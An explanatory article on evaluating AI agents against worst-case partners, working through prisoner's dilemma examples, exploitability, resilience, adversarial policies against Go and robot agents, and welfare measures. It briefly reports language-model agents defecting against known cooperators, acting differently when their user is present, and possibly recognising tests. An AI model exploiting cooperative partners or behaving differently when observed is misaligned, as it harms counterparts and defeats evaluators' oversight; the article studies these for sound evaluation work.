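# Worst-case partners in AI agent evaluation: worst for the agent, for both sides, or for third parties

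## Agents, partners and bystanders: the setting of the test

An AI agent is a program that takes actions on someone's behalf, such as buying, booking, bargaining or writing code. Most agents now run on large language models, systems trained on very large amounts of text to produce text. Many of their actions involve another party, which may also be an AI agent. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) describes emerging marketplaces in which AI agents negotiate and trade on both sides.

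Worst-case partner evaluation tests how an AI agent behaves towards others. The evaluator searches a set of possible partners for the one with which that agent gets the worst result, then studies how the two interact. "Worst" could mean worst for the agent, for both sides together, or for someone outside the interaction, and this choice determines which partner the search finds.

When a bicycle maker and a brake supplier let AI agents negotiate a supply contract, and the bicycle maker's agent is being tested, that agent is the evaluated agent. The supplier's agent is its partner, a term that covers any other player the evaluated agent interacts with, friendly or hostile. The customer who will ride the bicycle is a bystander, because they take no part in the negotiation but are affected by its outcome.

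### The same agent with different partners

Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, had one mid-sized open language model play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose separately whether to cooperate or defect. Each player scores more in that round by defecting, whatever the other does, but both score more if both cooperate than if both defect. The model played 50 games against each of five opponents that followed fixed rules. In one game that the paper shows in full, the opponent cooperated in every round, while the model cooperated for seven rounds and then defected for the remaining 23.

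An evaluator who had stopped after round seven would have judged the model cooperative. The model's reasoning text suggests why it later defected. In a later round against the same kind of opponent, Das and Dube tracked, sentence by sentence, how probable the model considered each type of opponent. Once it had settled on an opponent that always cooperates, it took as few as five more sentences to decide to defect. The model failed in a different way against an opponent that copied its last move. In almost half of the rounds, it had misidentified the opponent by the end of its reasoning, and as mutual defections accumulated, it increasingly mistook the copier for an opponent that always defects.

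That result comes from one model with 14 billion parameters, small by current standards, in one game. But agents' behaviour also depends on their partners in quite different set-ups. In *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark built on social dilemmas (games in which individual incentives pull against the common good), language models cooperated less with players who had cooperated in the previous round than with players who had no history yet. In *Emergence World* (2026), a platform where groups of language-model agents share a simulated world for weeks, agents that kept to the rules among copies of their own model behaved differently after long contact with agents from other model families. Agents in the two-party negotiations of *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) changed their behaviour when the simulated user they represented was present. Even a passive user had some effect,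 and the experiments do not fully explain why.

So there is no partner-free way to run such a test. Somebody has to pick the partners, and the usual way is to assemble a varied group and take an average. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a suite of tests for agents that learn by trial and reward, works like this: each test scenario combines a familiar game with a background population of players that the agents under test have never met. Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, write the average and its worst-case rival side by side:

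$$U_{\text{avg}}(\pi,\Sigma) = \frac{1}{|\Sigma|}\sum_{\sigma \in \Sigma} U(\pi,\sigma), \qquad U_{\min}(\pi,\Sigma) = \min_{\sigma \in \Sigma} U(\pi,\sigma)$$

Here $\pi$ is the evaluated agent, $\Sigma$ is a finite set of scenarios, each with its own partners, and $U(\pi,\sigma)$ is the agent's expected payoff in scenario $\sigma$.

Suppose an agent earns 12 with each of 99 partners and 0 with the hundredth. Its average is 11.88 and its worst case is 0. The average is a good forecast if the agent will later meet the same partners in the same proportions. The worst case is a lower bound on the agent's expected payoff with any mix of those hundred partners, because an average is never below its smallest term. Villin and colleagues prefer the worst case when performance must never fall below some level, and they give surgery as the example. However, the worst case doesn't show how often the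 bad partner will appear, and the bound doesn't cover partners outside the hundred.

*CooT* (2025), a study of agents that must coordinate with unfamiliar teammates, repeated its comparison of methods on two further sets of randomly drawn partners and found that the methods' relative performance stayed stable. This is decent evidence about average performance but very weak evidence about worst cases, because both random sets could easily miss the worst partner.

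### Payoffs, strategies and kinds of game

The vocabulary comes from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for one player. For a company's negotiating agent, it might be the profit on the contract. A strategy is a rule that determines the player's next move, or the odds of each move, after every possible history of play. A best response to a strategy is a strategy that earns the highest possible payoff against it. In rock-paper-scissors, the best response to a player who always shows rock is to always show paper.

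Games differ in how far the players' interests agree. In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. Two agents haggling only over the price of a single item are close to this. In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly agree and partly clash. For example, when a contract covers price, delivery dates and quality, some contracts are better for both sides than others. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, add the case of fully shared objectives, such as several agents working for one owner. They regard nearly all real strategic interactions as mixed-motive.

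In a two-player zero-sum game, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy has a guaranteed payoff even if the opponent departs from equilibrium, as Hammond and colleagues point out. A designer can therefore build a strong player without knowing who the opponent will be. The meanings of "worst" also mostly coincide in these games. The opponent that hurts the agent most is the one that plays best for itself, so exploitability (how much a best-responding opponent can gain against a strategy) is a natural measure. No opponent can lower the sum of the two payoffs, because that sum never changes. Conflict, which Hammond and colleagues define as an outcome in a mixed-motive game that could be improved for someone without making anyone worse off, can't occur either. The only separate harm still possible is to a bystander.

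In mixed-motive games, the worst partner for the agent can differ from the worst partner for both sides or for third parties. A partner can harm both the agent and itself, or both can do well while someone else is harmed.

### What an agent can do and what it tends to do

A disposition is something an agent tends to do, as opposed to a capability, which is something it can do. Much of the literature calls dispositions "propensities", including the Cooperative AI Foundation's call for research proposals, *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities*. Deception is the standard example, because an agent may be able to deceive but hardly ever do it. In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) define cooperativeness as a preference for joint outcomes and competitiveness as a preference for relative advantage. They measure the two separately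 because an agent can be high on both, as in team games.

Affonso's experiments show that models with similar capability can differ widely in how often they cooperate. He had 25 language models from seven developers play 38 classic games, against each other and against fixed strategies. On coordination games, which mainly test competence, all the models scored between 0.62 and 0.85, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The rates also changed so much within a developer's line of models that a test result for one version is a poor guide to the next. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3 to 1.5 per cent over successive generations, while in Google's Flash line it rose from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent.

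It is harder to tell what cooperation means. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 per cent of the time in the last of ten rounds, when the other player could no longer punish a defection. Gemini 3 Pro began at 87 per cent and dropped to zero in the last round. Affonso reads Claude's pattern as cooperation that the model values for its own sake, but he concedes that such a model may not be inclined to reason backwards from the end of the game. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* likewise warns that cooperation can give false reassurance when it comes from strategic incompetence. A worst-case partner helps by putting the agent in a situation where a bad disposition would show. If nothing bad happens, though, the evaluator still has to find out whether the agent was unable or disinclined to behave badly.

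### The general form of a worst-case test

Every test of this kind has the same skeleton. Write $a$ for the evaluated agent's strategy and $P$ for the set of admissible partners, meaning the partners among which the evaluator looks for the worst. Write $q(a,p)$ for the adversarial target, the quantity that the worst-case partner must make as bad as possible when $a$ meets $p$. Then the worst-case partner is

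$$p^*(a) \in \arg\min_{p \in P} \; q(a,p)$$

or the maximum, if $q$ counts a harm. The evaluator lets $a$ play with $p^*(a)$ and reports a score, $s(a, p^*(a))$.

The worst-case partner $p^*(a)$ depends on the agent, so two agents that take the same test will usually face different partners. It also depends on $P$, the set of possible partners. Which partners belong in $P$ is contested, because an unrestricted set includes partners that ruin the outcome even when this harms themselves. If the evaluator searches only part of $P$, the worst partner found may be less bad than the true worst one, so a reassuring result may only mean that the search was poor.

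The formula uses two letters, $q$ and $s$, where many descriptions of such tests use one, because the quantity that selects the partner and the quantity that scores the outcome are separate choices. They may coincide, as in the worst-case utility of Villin and colleagues, where the agent's payoff is used for both. But suppose the evaluator picks the brake supplier's agent that pushes the bicycle maker's profit lowest, and then checks how the customer fared. If the customer came to no harm, the test has shown only that the evaluated agent did not hurt the customer while it was losing badly. Another partner might still lead it to do so, perhaps one that offers the bicycle maker an excellent deal.

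Existing evaluations differ in how they choose an agent's partners and whose outcomes they score. Melting Pot samples its background players from a prepared population and does not look for a worst one. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) defines the score as the average return of the evaluated players, excluding the background players. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that put language-model agents into text-based situations such as haggling over fruit or deciding whether to strike, sometimes as the majority of the group and sometimes as lone visitors. The organisers modelled the background players on common human behaviour, including naive altruists and stubborn types. Under their protocol, an agent's score is the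 share of the whole group that plays cooperatively together, so its own payoff does not enter directly.

Methods for selecting partners also vary. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026), which uses cooperative kitchen games, compares how each candidate partner's ideal teammate behaves and keeps the twelve candidates whose ideal teammates differ most. This gives a diverse set, though the paper does not claim that any member is the worst. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) includes a training method that favours co-players with high regret, the gap between the best result achievable with a given partner and the result the agent got. High regret differs from low payoff because a partner with whom nobody could do well produces a low payoff but no regret.

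*Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026), which presents a platform for mixed-motive games, notes that two algorithms with indistinguishable results under one reward may behave quite differently under another, so a published ranking can be an artefact of the reward. The platform lets users choose between each player's private payoff, a weighted mix that includes partners' payoffs, and the group average. This caution applies even more strongly when a quantity also determines whom the agent meets.

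### A prisoner's dilemma in three rounds

A prisoner's dilemma played for exactly three rounds is enough to show how the targets differ. The payoffs for each round are below, and each player's total is the sum across rounds.

| Evaluated agent | Partner | Agent's payoff | Partner's payoff | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cooperates | cooperates | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| cooperates | defects | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| defects | cooperates | 5 | 0 | 5 |
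| defects | defects | 1 | 1 | 2 |

In any single round, a player scores more by defecting, getting 5 instead of 4 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Yet if both defect they get 1 each, while if both cooperate they get 4 each. Over three rounds, a player can score from 0 to 15, and the two players' combined score can range from 6 to 24.

Both players know when the game ends. In the last round, no later move remains to punish a defection, so a player who cares only about its own payoff defects. Both players can foresee this, so cooperating in round two cannot secure cooperation in round three. Such players therefore defect in round two as well, and by the same reasoning in round one. This argument is called backward induction. People do not follow it strictly. Affonso puts human cooperation in the final round of such games at typically 10 to 20 per cent.

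The test evaluates three strategies as agents: always defect, always cooperate, and tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. The Cooperative AI Foundation uses always cooperate as its example of pure altruism, which it wants to keep distinct from cooperativeness. Das and Dube, like Affonso, used all three strategies as fixed opponents for language models rather than as the agents under evaluation.

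They are simple enough to allow exact answers. None of the three involves chance, so once the evaluated strategy is known, any partner that also avoids chance amounts to a sequence of three moves, and there are only $2^3 = 8$ such sequences. If a partner randomises, its expected result is a weighted average of the eight results and cannot be worse than the worst of them, so checking the eight sequences is enough to find the worst case.

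The game cannot predict how real agents behave. The Cooperative AI Foundation gives several reasons why toy dilemmas are weak evidence of this: they are much simpler than real situations, famous games probably appear in the models' training data, the wording of the prompt can change the answer, and a model may recognise that it is taking a test. These problems do not arise when three fixed rules play the agent, but the results then apply only to those rules and the definitions.

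### Four targets

The bicycle maker and the brake supplier can illustrate each adversarial target. If the target is the evaluated agent's payoff, the worst partner is the supplier's agent that leaves the bicycle maker with the least profit. If it is joint welfare, defined here as the sum of the two payoffs, the worst partner is the one with which the two companies together earn least, whichever of them bears the loss. If it is conflict, the worst partner is the one whose threats and ultimatums cause talks with the bicycle maker's agent to break down, even though a contract that suited both companies was available. If it is harm to bystanders, the worst partner is the one that proposes cheaper brakes without the safety test, splits the saving with the bicycle maker, and leaves the customer with the risk.

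## The partner that is worst for the agent itself

A company that lets an AI agent negotiate for it will want to know how badly the agent could do. It can find out by testing the agent against a partner that tries to minimize the agent's payoff. A related measure, exploitability, is how much a clever partner could gain by playing against the agent. In mixed-motive games, the two measures can differ widely.

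### The guarantee and the gain

Write $u_a(a,p)$ for the evaluated agent's expected payoff when its strategy $a$ meets the partner $p$, and let the set $P$ contain every strategy that the game allows. The agent's guaranteed payoff is

$$g(a) = \min_{p \in P} \; u_a(a,p)$$

A maximin strategy makes $g(a)$ as high as possible. Schmid (2021), in *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, explains the idea with a choice between two chess moves. One wins a pawn whatever the opponent replies, while the other wins a rook against almost every reply but loses the queen to one. A maximin player chooses the move that wins the pawn.

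In two-player zero-sum games, John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 shows how good a guarantee can get. The most that one player can guarantee itself equals the least to which the other can hold it, and this amount, $v$, is the value of the game. Schmid measures a strategy by how far its guarantee falls short of the value:

$$\delta(a) = v - g(a)$$

In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the value is 0. A player who always shows rock is guaranteed only −1, because the opponent may always show paper, so the shortfall is 1. A player who picks each shape at random with equal probability is guaranteed an average of 0, so there is no shortfall.

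The measure is unambiguous here because the partner that lowers the agent's payoff most also gets the highest payoff itself. Schmid also shows that a player with no shortfall in either seat (for example, as White and as Black) can't lose on average to any opponent. Such a player may not win much, since a maximin strategy doesn't necessarily exploit an opponent's mistakes.

A more general formula averages over the players. Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, write it as

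$$e(\pi) = \frac{1}{|N|} \sum_{i \in N} \left[ \max_{\pi_i'} u_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - u_i(\pi) \right]$$

Here $N$ is the set of players, $\pi$ lists one strategy for each of them, and $\pi_{-i}$ is that list without player $i$. Each bracket is the amount that player $i$ could gain by switching to a best response while the others keep their strategies. No bracket can be negative, because player $i$ can always keep the current strategy. The average is therefore zero exactly when no player can gain by switching alone, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium. In a two-player zero-sum game the terms $u_i(\pi)$ cancel, and $e(\pi)$ equals the average of the two players' shortfalls.

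The formula scores a list of strategies, one for each player, so an evaluator who wants a number for one agent has to put a copy of it in every seat. The result is how much a player could gain by replacing one copy and playing its best against the rest. Outside two-player zero-sum games, this gain doesn't determine the agent's guarantee. Schmid gives small examples in which maximin strategies don't form a Nash equilibrium and equilibrium strategies aren't maximin. He also points out that two players can both do very badly if they follow strategies from different equilibria.

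### The three-round game

In the three-round prisoner's dilemma, checking all eight sequences of partner moves gives exact values for the three strategies.

| Agent's strategy | Payoff with its own copy | Guaranteed payoff | Most a partner can gain by deviating from self-play | Agent's payoff when the partner does so |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Tit-for-tat | 12 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
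| Always cooperate | 12 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

An agent that always defects gets at least 1 in every round, and no partner can do better than defect in return. An agent that always cooperates scores 0 against a partner that always defects, and that partner scores 15, compared with 12 for a cooperative partner. Against a partner that always defects, tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then defects, so it scores 0, 1 and 1. The agent that always defects therefore comes first on both measures, although it earns a quarter as much with a copy of itself as the other agents earn with copies of themselves.

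The worst partner for tit-for-tat is the constant defector, which holds it to 2 but earns only 7 itself. The highest-scoring partner cooperates twice and defects in the last round, earning 13 while tit-for-tat still gets 8. An evaluator looking for the agent's lowest score would therefore test it against a different partner than one looking for the partner's highest score.

*Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) describes tit-for-tat as a strategy that reciprocates cooperation while minimising exploitation by a selfish partner, and the arithmetic supports this. After exploiting tit-for-tat once, a partner has to cooperate while tit-for-tat defects, which gives tit-for-tat 5 points, before it can exploit tit-for-tat again. Over $n$ rounds tit-for-tat therefore guarantees $n-1$, one point less than always defect, however long the game lasts. Tit-for-tat earns $4n$ when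 paired with its own copy, while always defect earns $n$ with its own. Ranking the two by guaranteed payoff puts always defect ahead at every length and doesn't show how little tit-for-tat gives up by cooperating.

The gain can also be large when nobody gets hurt. One strategy defects in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. It guarantees the agent 3, the same as always defect. Two copies of it defect throughout and get 3 each. If a partner that cooperates twice and then defects replaces one copy, the partner gets 0, 4 and 5, a total of 9 and a gain of 6. By the formula, this strategy is twice as exploitable as always cooperate. But the agent gets 5, 4 and 0, also a total of 9, which is three times what it got against its copy.

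Even a real gain may be outweighed by what the partner must do to get it. To profit from tit-for-tat, a partner must know which round is the last. Halpern (2008), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, assumes that players discount later rewards and that using memory lowers their payoff, however slightly. In a long enough game, counting the rounds then lowers a player's payoff by more than the last defection raises it, so two players using tit-for-tat are in equilibrium. The exploitability of tit-for-tat falls to zero, although the strategy is unchanged.

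### Resilience and immunity

Halpern's paper also distinguishes between a partner's gain and an agent's loss. A set of strategies is *$k$-resilient* if coalitions of up to $k$ players do not gain by deviating from it. It is *$t$-immune* if deviations by up to $t$ players do not hurt the players who stick to it.

He illustrates the difference with a bargaining game. If all the agents stay and bargain, each gets 2. If any leave, those who leave get 1 and those who stay get 0. Staying is resilient against coalitions of any size, because anyone who leaves gets 1 instead of 2, and its exploitability is zero. Yet it isn't even 1-immune, because a single departure reduces the payoff of everyone who stays from 2 to 0. Staying guarantees an agent only 0 and leaving guarantees 1, so the maximin strategy is to leave.

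Whether walking out is sensible depends on how often others do it. Suppose an agent bargains with nine others, each of whom has an independent 5 per cent chance of leaving. All nine stay about 63 per cent of the time, and staying is worth 1.26 on average, more than the certain 1 from leaving. If each has a 10 per cent chance of leaving, staying is worth only about 0.77. The guaranteed payoff and the exploitability are the same in both cases.

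According to Halpern, players may deviate for a lower payoff because their computers are faulty, they misunderstand the game, or they want something other than what the model assumes. His example of the last is the file-sharing network Gnutella, where sharing brought risks and no reward. Almost 70 per cent of users shared nothing, as the standard account predicts, but the top 1 per cent of sharing hosts supplied nearly half of all responses. The payoffs an evaluator assigns to the partners may likewise miss what motivates them. This can undermine a resilience result, which depends on those payoffs, but an immunity result holds whatever the deviators' payoffs are.

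Exploitability also considers only one player deviating at a time. In another of Halpern's games, each player chooses 0 or 1. If all choose 0, each gets 1. If exactly two choose 1, those two get 2 each and the others get nothing. In every other case, all get nothing. When all choose 0, exploitability is zero because nobody can gain by switching alone, but any two players who switch together double their payoff at the others' expense. Halpern calls a set of strategies $(k,t)$-robust if it is both $k$-resilient and $t$-immune. A Nash equilibrium is only $(1,0)$-robust, and a solution that meets any stronger combination isn't guaranteed to exist.

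With two players, immunity alone can always be achieved. *Does Nash Envy Immunity?* (Yu, 2018) proves this by building a second game in which each player's payoff is the negative of the other's original payoff, so players gain by hurting each other. At a Nash equilibrium of the second game, neither player can hurt the other any further by deviating, so the same pair of strategies is immune in the original game.

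Yu also gives an example in which the immune outcome is poor. Two people choose between the cinema and the shops. They get 4 each if both go to the cinema and 0 each if both go shopping. If they split up, the one at the shops gets 3 and the one at the cinema gets 1. Going to the cinema is better for each of them whatever the other does, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to go there. That outcome isn't immune, because either person can go shopping instead and cut the other's payoff from 4 to 1. Shopping together is immune, but only because both are already at 0. Mutual defection in the three-round game is somewhat similar. Neither player can hurt the other further, because each already gets the least that an opponent can force on it.

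### Training an agent for its own worst case

These examples suggest that an agent selected for its worst-case payoff will stop cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma. Villin and colleagues tested this with the same payoffs and number of rounds (three) as the worked example here. The agent could base each move on the whole history of play. It learned with nine fixed partners, including an unconditional cooperator, an unconditional defector, tit-for-tat, a player that cooperates until the other side first defects, and one that moves at random. The agent also played copies of itself, and its score in those games was the average over the copies.

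The training methods differed in how much weight each partner received. One method started with equal weights and computed the agent's payoff with every partner. It then alternated between moving weight towards the partners with which the agent did worst and changing the agent's strategy to do better under the new weights. A second method did the same with regret in place of payoff. The other methods kept the weights equal throughout, trained the agent with its own earlier versions, or trained it only with its current copies. Villin and colleagues then tested each agent with 512 new partners, all randomised strategies close to the original nine. In the table, a high payoff and a low regret are good.

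| What the agent trained on | Average payoff | Worst-case payoff | Worst-case regret | Average payoff, new partners | Worst-case payoff, new partners | Worst-case regret, new partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case payoff | 7.69 | 3.00 | 9.00 | 8.34 | 3.00 | 9.00 |
| Worst-case regret | 8.23 | 2.26 | 3.79 | 7.96 | 2.78 | 4.35 |
| All partners equally | 8.54 | 2.00 | 4.97 | 8.07 | 2.48 | 5.63 |
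| Its own earlier versions | 7.06 | 0.14 | 10.56 | 6.33 | 0.56 | 9.96 |
| Its own copies | 7.25 | 0.47 | 10.19 | 6.49 | 0.86 | 9.65 |
| Nothing (random moves) | 7.40 | 1.50 | 5.50 | 7.47 | 2.18 | 5.20 |

The agent that trained on worst-case payoff reached 3.00, the highest guarantee possible in this game, with a strategy that strongly favoured defection. The agent that trained on regret guaranteed 0.74 less but cut its worst regret by more than half. Training with equal weights produced a strategy close to cooperating until the partner defects. Against a partner that always defects, cooperating until the partner defects scores 0, 1 and 1, which adds up to the 2.00 in the table.

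Villin and colleagues attribute the first agent's lean towards defection to its experience in training. It did worst with the unconditional defector, so the method shifted weight to that partner and the agent stopped meeting partners that cooperate. It learned only to defect against defection, so it had no sensible response to a partner that cooperated. This comes from the training method as much as from the target, and Villin and colleagues suggest that another strategy could match the 3.00 with better regret and overall performance.

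That is only partly possible. To earn 3 from a constant defector, an agent has to defect in every round as long as its partner does. Two copies of such an agent therefore defect throughout and get 3 each, where two cooperating copies would get 12 each. This is the regret of 9 in the table, and nothing the agent learns about friendlier partners can reduce it. With some other partners, an agent can do better than always defecting and still guarantee 3. For example, a strategy that defects first and then copies its partner earns 10 with tit-for-tat, while always defecting earns 7.

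The result with new partners is less impressive than it looks. Villin and colleagues prove a limit on how far an agent's worst-case payoff can fall when it meets partners close to those it trained with. For the distance, game length and payoffs in this experiment, that limit is 11.25, far more than the 3 points at stake, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee here. But an agent that answers defection with defection is guaranteed 3 points with any partner, because it gets 1 in each round until the partner first cooperates and 5 in that round.

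Training for the worst case doesn't produce defectors in every game. Villin and colleagues repeated the comparison in a cooking game in which two players deliver soup and receive the same reward for each dish. On the Melting Pot suite's own test scenarios, the agent trained on worst-case payoff averaged 273.8, against 171.8 for the agent trained on all partners equally. Their worst-case scores were 224.9 and 106.3. A partner that lowers the agent's payoff here lowers its own by as much, so preparing for the worst partner means learning to work with clumsy ones. Training also picked a partner at random 5 per cent of the time, so the agent continued to meet the others. The comparison used three training runs per method in two kitchen layouts, but the gaps are much larger than the reported errors. In the prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs create an incentive to defect, and searching for the agent's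 worst partner brings out that incentive.

### The case for testing the agent's own payoff

An agent acts for somebody, and that person bears its losses. If the bicycle maker's agent can't end up with a contract below a certain profit, whatever the brake supplier's agent does, the bicycle maker can rely on this without knowing who the other side will be or what they want. A guarantee that covers every possible partner also covers any smaller set, so it holds even if people disagree about which partners are realistic. A high average score doesn't provide such a guarantee. In the experiment by Villin and colleagues, the agent trained with copies of itself averaged 7.25, almost as much as the defecting agent's 7.69, but scored 0.47 with its worst partner.

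Testing for the agent's worst payoff also doesn't require a judgment about anyone else's welfare. The evaluator only needs to know what the agent's owner wants, which can be hard to work out, but the owner can answer that question. To test for the worst joint result, the evaluator has to decide how to add up gains and losses to different people, and to test for harm to third parties, they have to decide who counts and what harm is.

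Computing exact exploitability requires a pass through every possible course of the game, which is infeasible for large games. But Schmid notes that once the evaluated agent's strategy is fixed, the game becomes an ordinary single-player learning problem, and a program can be trained to solve it approximately. Training such an opponent, called an *adversarial policy*, has revealed serious weaknesses in strong systems. A win proves the weakness is real, and anyone can replay it, but a better attacker might succeed where this one fails.

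In 2020 Gleave and colleagues trained such opponents against simulated robots that had learned by playing against themselves. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (Czempin and Gleave, 2022) reports that the attackers needed only 3 per cent of the training steps their victims had received. In a game where the attacker had to stop the other robot from getting past, the attacker fell over and curled into a ball. This would be a weak strategy against most opponents, but it destabilised the victim. Further training against the attacker made the victim robust to that one attacker, but a newly trained attacker beat it again, and the victim had also become worse at playing normal opponents.

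Czempin and Gleave tried a broader defence, training agents against populations of opponents in two simpler zero-sum games. In a game of laser tag, attackers needed more training to beat agents that had faced 20 to 80 opponents than to beat agents that had only played themselves, although the results were noisy. In the other game, where one player has to work out which of two landmarks the other is heading for, training against more than two opponents brought no significant further benefit. The attack failed in this second game until Czempin and Gleave added a channel for the players to send each other signals, leaving the rest of the game unchanged. They think the attack then worked because the victim had more to observe and misread. The signals were arbitrary tokens, not language, so this is at most a hint about agents that negotiate in words.

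They also expect agents from zero-sum games to be harder to exploit than agents from games in which both sides can gain, because the latter may have learned to cooperate in ways an opponent can abuse. They did not test this, but it fits the prisoner's dilemma results, in which agents that had trained with copies or earlier versions of themselves had the lowest guarantees, lower even than random play.

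Later work has made the weaknesses look harder to remove. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, studied programs that play Go far better than any human but still lose to simple adversarial strategies. They tried three defences: training on hand-made examples of the known attack, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different network architecture. Some of these stopped the known attacks, but none withstood a freshly trained attacker, and most of the reliable new attacks belonged to the same family as the old ones. They chose Go because it should be a favourable case for robustness, with very strong players and a purely adversarial game.

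Trying to infer what an opponent is hiding can also make an agent more exploitable. Li and colleagues measured the exploitability of search programs written by a language model, using small games with hidden cards or dice. One component inferred the opponent's hidden state from its moves. Switching it on raised exploitability from 0.91 to 1.21 in a simplified poker game and from 0.47 to 0.57 in liar's dice. They attribute this to the fact that a worst-case opponent can mislead the component by bluffing. They had not optimised the programs for low exploitability.

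The size of an exploitability score is harder to interpret than the fact that an attack succeeded. Schmid notes that a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play has the same exploitability as a program that always resigns. Czempin and Gleave therefore report how many training steps an attacker needs before it starts to win. This measure distinguishes an agent that loses to anybody from one that loses only to an opponent built to beat it.

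## The partner that is worst for both sides together

A platform that hosts negotiations between AI agents may care less about which side wins than about whether the two sides reach good agreements. To test an agent from this point of view, the evaluator looks for the partner with which the two players together do worst. Write $u_p(a,p)$ for the partner's payoff, next to the agent's $u_a(a,p)$. If joint welfare is the sum of the payoffs, the target is

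$$W(a,p) = u_a(a,p) + u_p(a,p)$$

and the agent's worst-case joint welfare is the lowest value of $W(a,p)$ that any admissible partner can bring about. With more than two players, the sum covers all of them.

### Where the target differs from the agent's own payoff

If two players always receive the same reward, their joint total is twice the agent's own payoff, so the same partners minimise both. In the shared-reward cooking game of Villin and colleagues, a search for the worst joint result would therefore have found the same partners as their search for the agent's worst payoff.

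In a zero-sum game, the two sides' total payoff is fixed, so every partner ties for worst and a search can't single one out. The same is true of the board game Diplomacy, in which seven players compete for territory and only one can win outright. Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues (2023) note in *Welfare Diplomacy* that the sum of the players' expected payoffs in Diplomacy is constant.

Looking for the partner that gives the two sides the lowest combined payoff is a distinct test only in mixed-motive games. In these games, a partner can lower the combined payoff by hurting the agent, itself or both. A partner that hurts the agent badly may still leave the combined payoff high because it gains so much.

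### The three-round game

In the three-round prisoner's dilemma, the partner that always defects produces the lowest total with each of the three strategies.

| Agent's strategy | Agent's payoff | Partner's payoff | Worst-case joint welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| Always cooperate | 0 | 15 | 15 |

The same partner also gives each agent its own lowest payoff, but ranking the agents by that payoff reverses their ranking by joint total. Whenever an agent cooperates with a defector instead of defecting, it loses 1 point and the partner gains 4, so the total rises by 3. Always cooperate does this in all three rounds and tit-for-tat only in the first. No strategy can guarantee a total above 15, because the total against a constant defector is at most 5 per round. Always cooperate guarantees 15 but earns nothing itself against that partner.

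The partner that is worst for the agent isn't always the one that is worst for both sides together. For example, an agent might cooperate until its partner first cooperates and defect from then on. Its own payoff is lowest against a constant defector, where it gets 0 and the partner gets 15. The total is lowest, at 12, against a partner that cooperates once and then defects, because both sides defect after the first round and each gets 4, 1 and 1. An evaluator who tested only the agent's own worst case would never see it defect against a partner that had cooperated.

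### Sum, product or minimum

Adding payoffs is only one way to combine them. Mukobi and colleagues use Nash welfare, the product of the players' payoffs after subtracting what each would get if they failed to agree (its disagreement point):

$$w^{\text{Nash}} = \prod_i (u_i - d_i)$$

Another option is egalitarian welfare, the payoff of the worst-off player. With disagreement points of zero, these measures give the following worst cases in the three-round game.

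| Agent's strategy | Lowest sum | Lowest product | Lowest minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 9 | 14 | 2 |
| Always cooperate | 15 | 0 | 0 |

Tit-for-tat comes first when the two players' payoffs are combined by product or minimum instead of sum. Always defect falls to zero because its worst partner becomes the one that always cooperates, which gets nothing while the agent gets 15. The sum for that pairing is 15. Always defect therefore loses points under the sum for the value it destroys with another defector, and under the product and the minimum for exploiting a cooperator. Always cooperate scores zero on both the product and the minimum because a defector can exploit it. The product is also a coarse measure at the low end, since it is zero whenever any player gets nothing, however well the others do.

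Adding payoffs makes sense only if a point means the same to both players. Suppose someone records the partner's payoffs in smaller units, so that each number is ten times as large but the game is otherwise the same. If the agent always defects, the total is now 33 with a constant defector and 15 with a constant cooperator, so the cooperator becomes the worst partner. If the agent always cooperates, the total is 150 with a constant defector (0 for the agent and 150 for the partner) and 132 with a constant cooperator (12 and 120), so the worst partner changes here too.

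The product avoids this problem, because changing one player's units multiplies every outcome by the same number and doesn't change which partner is worst. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, list this property for the Nash product and note that the sum and the minimum lack it. Measuring outcomes in money may not solve the problem for the bicycle maker and the brake supplier, because a euro can matter more to a small firm than to a large one. An evaluator who reports a total takes a position, intentionally or not, on how much a euro matters to each firm.

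### The price of malice

The total for both sides can include or exclude a hostile partner's own losses. Moscibroda, Schmid and Wattenhofer (2006) exclude them in *When Selfish Meets Evil*, which models selfish players that each try to lower their own cost and malicious players that try to make the overall result as bad as possible, whatever it costs them. If the total included the malicious players' costs, they could ruin it simply by raising those costs. Moscibroda and colleagues also see no particular reason to care about those costs.

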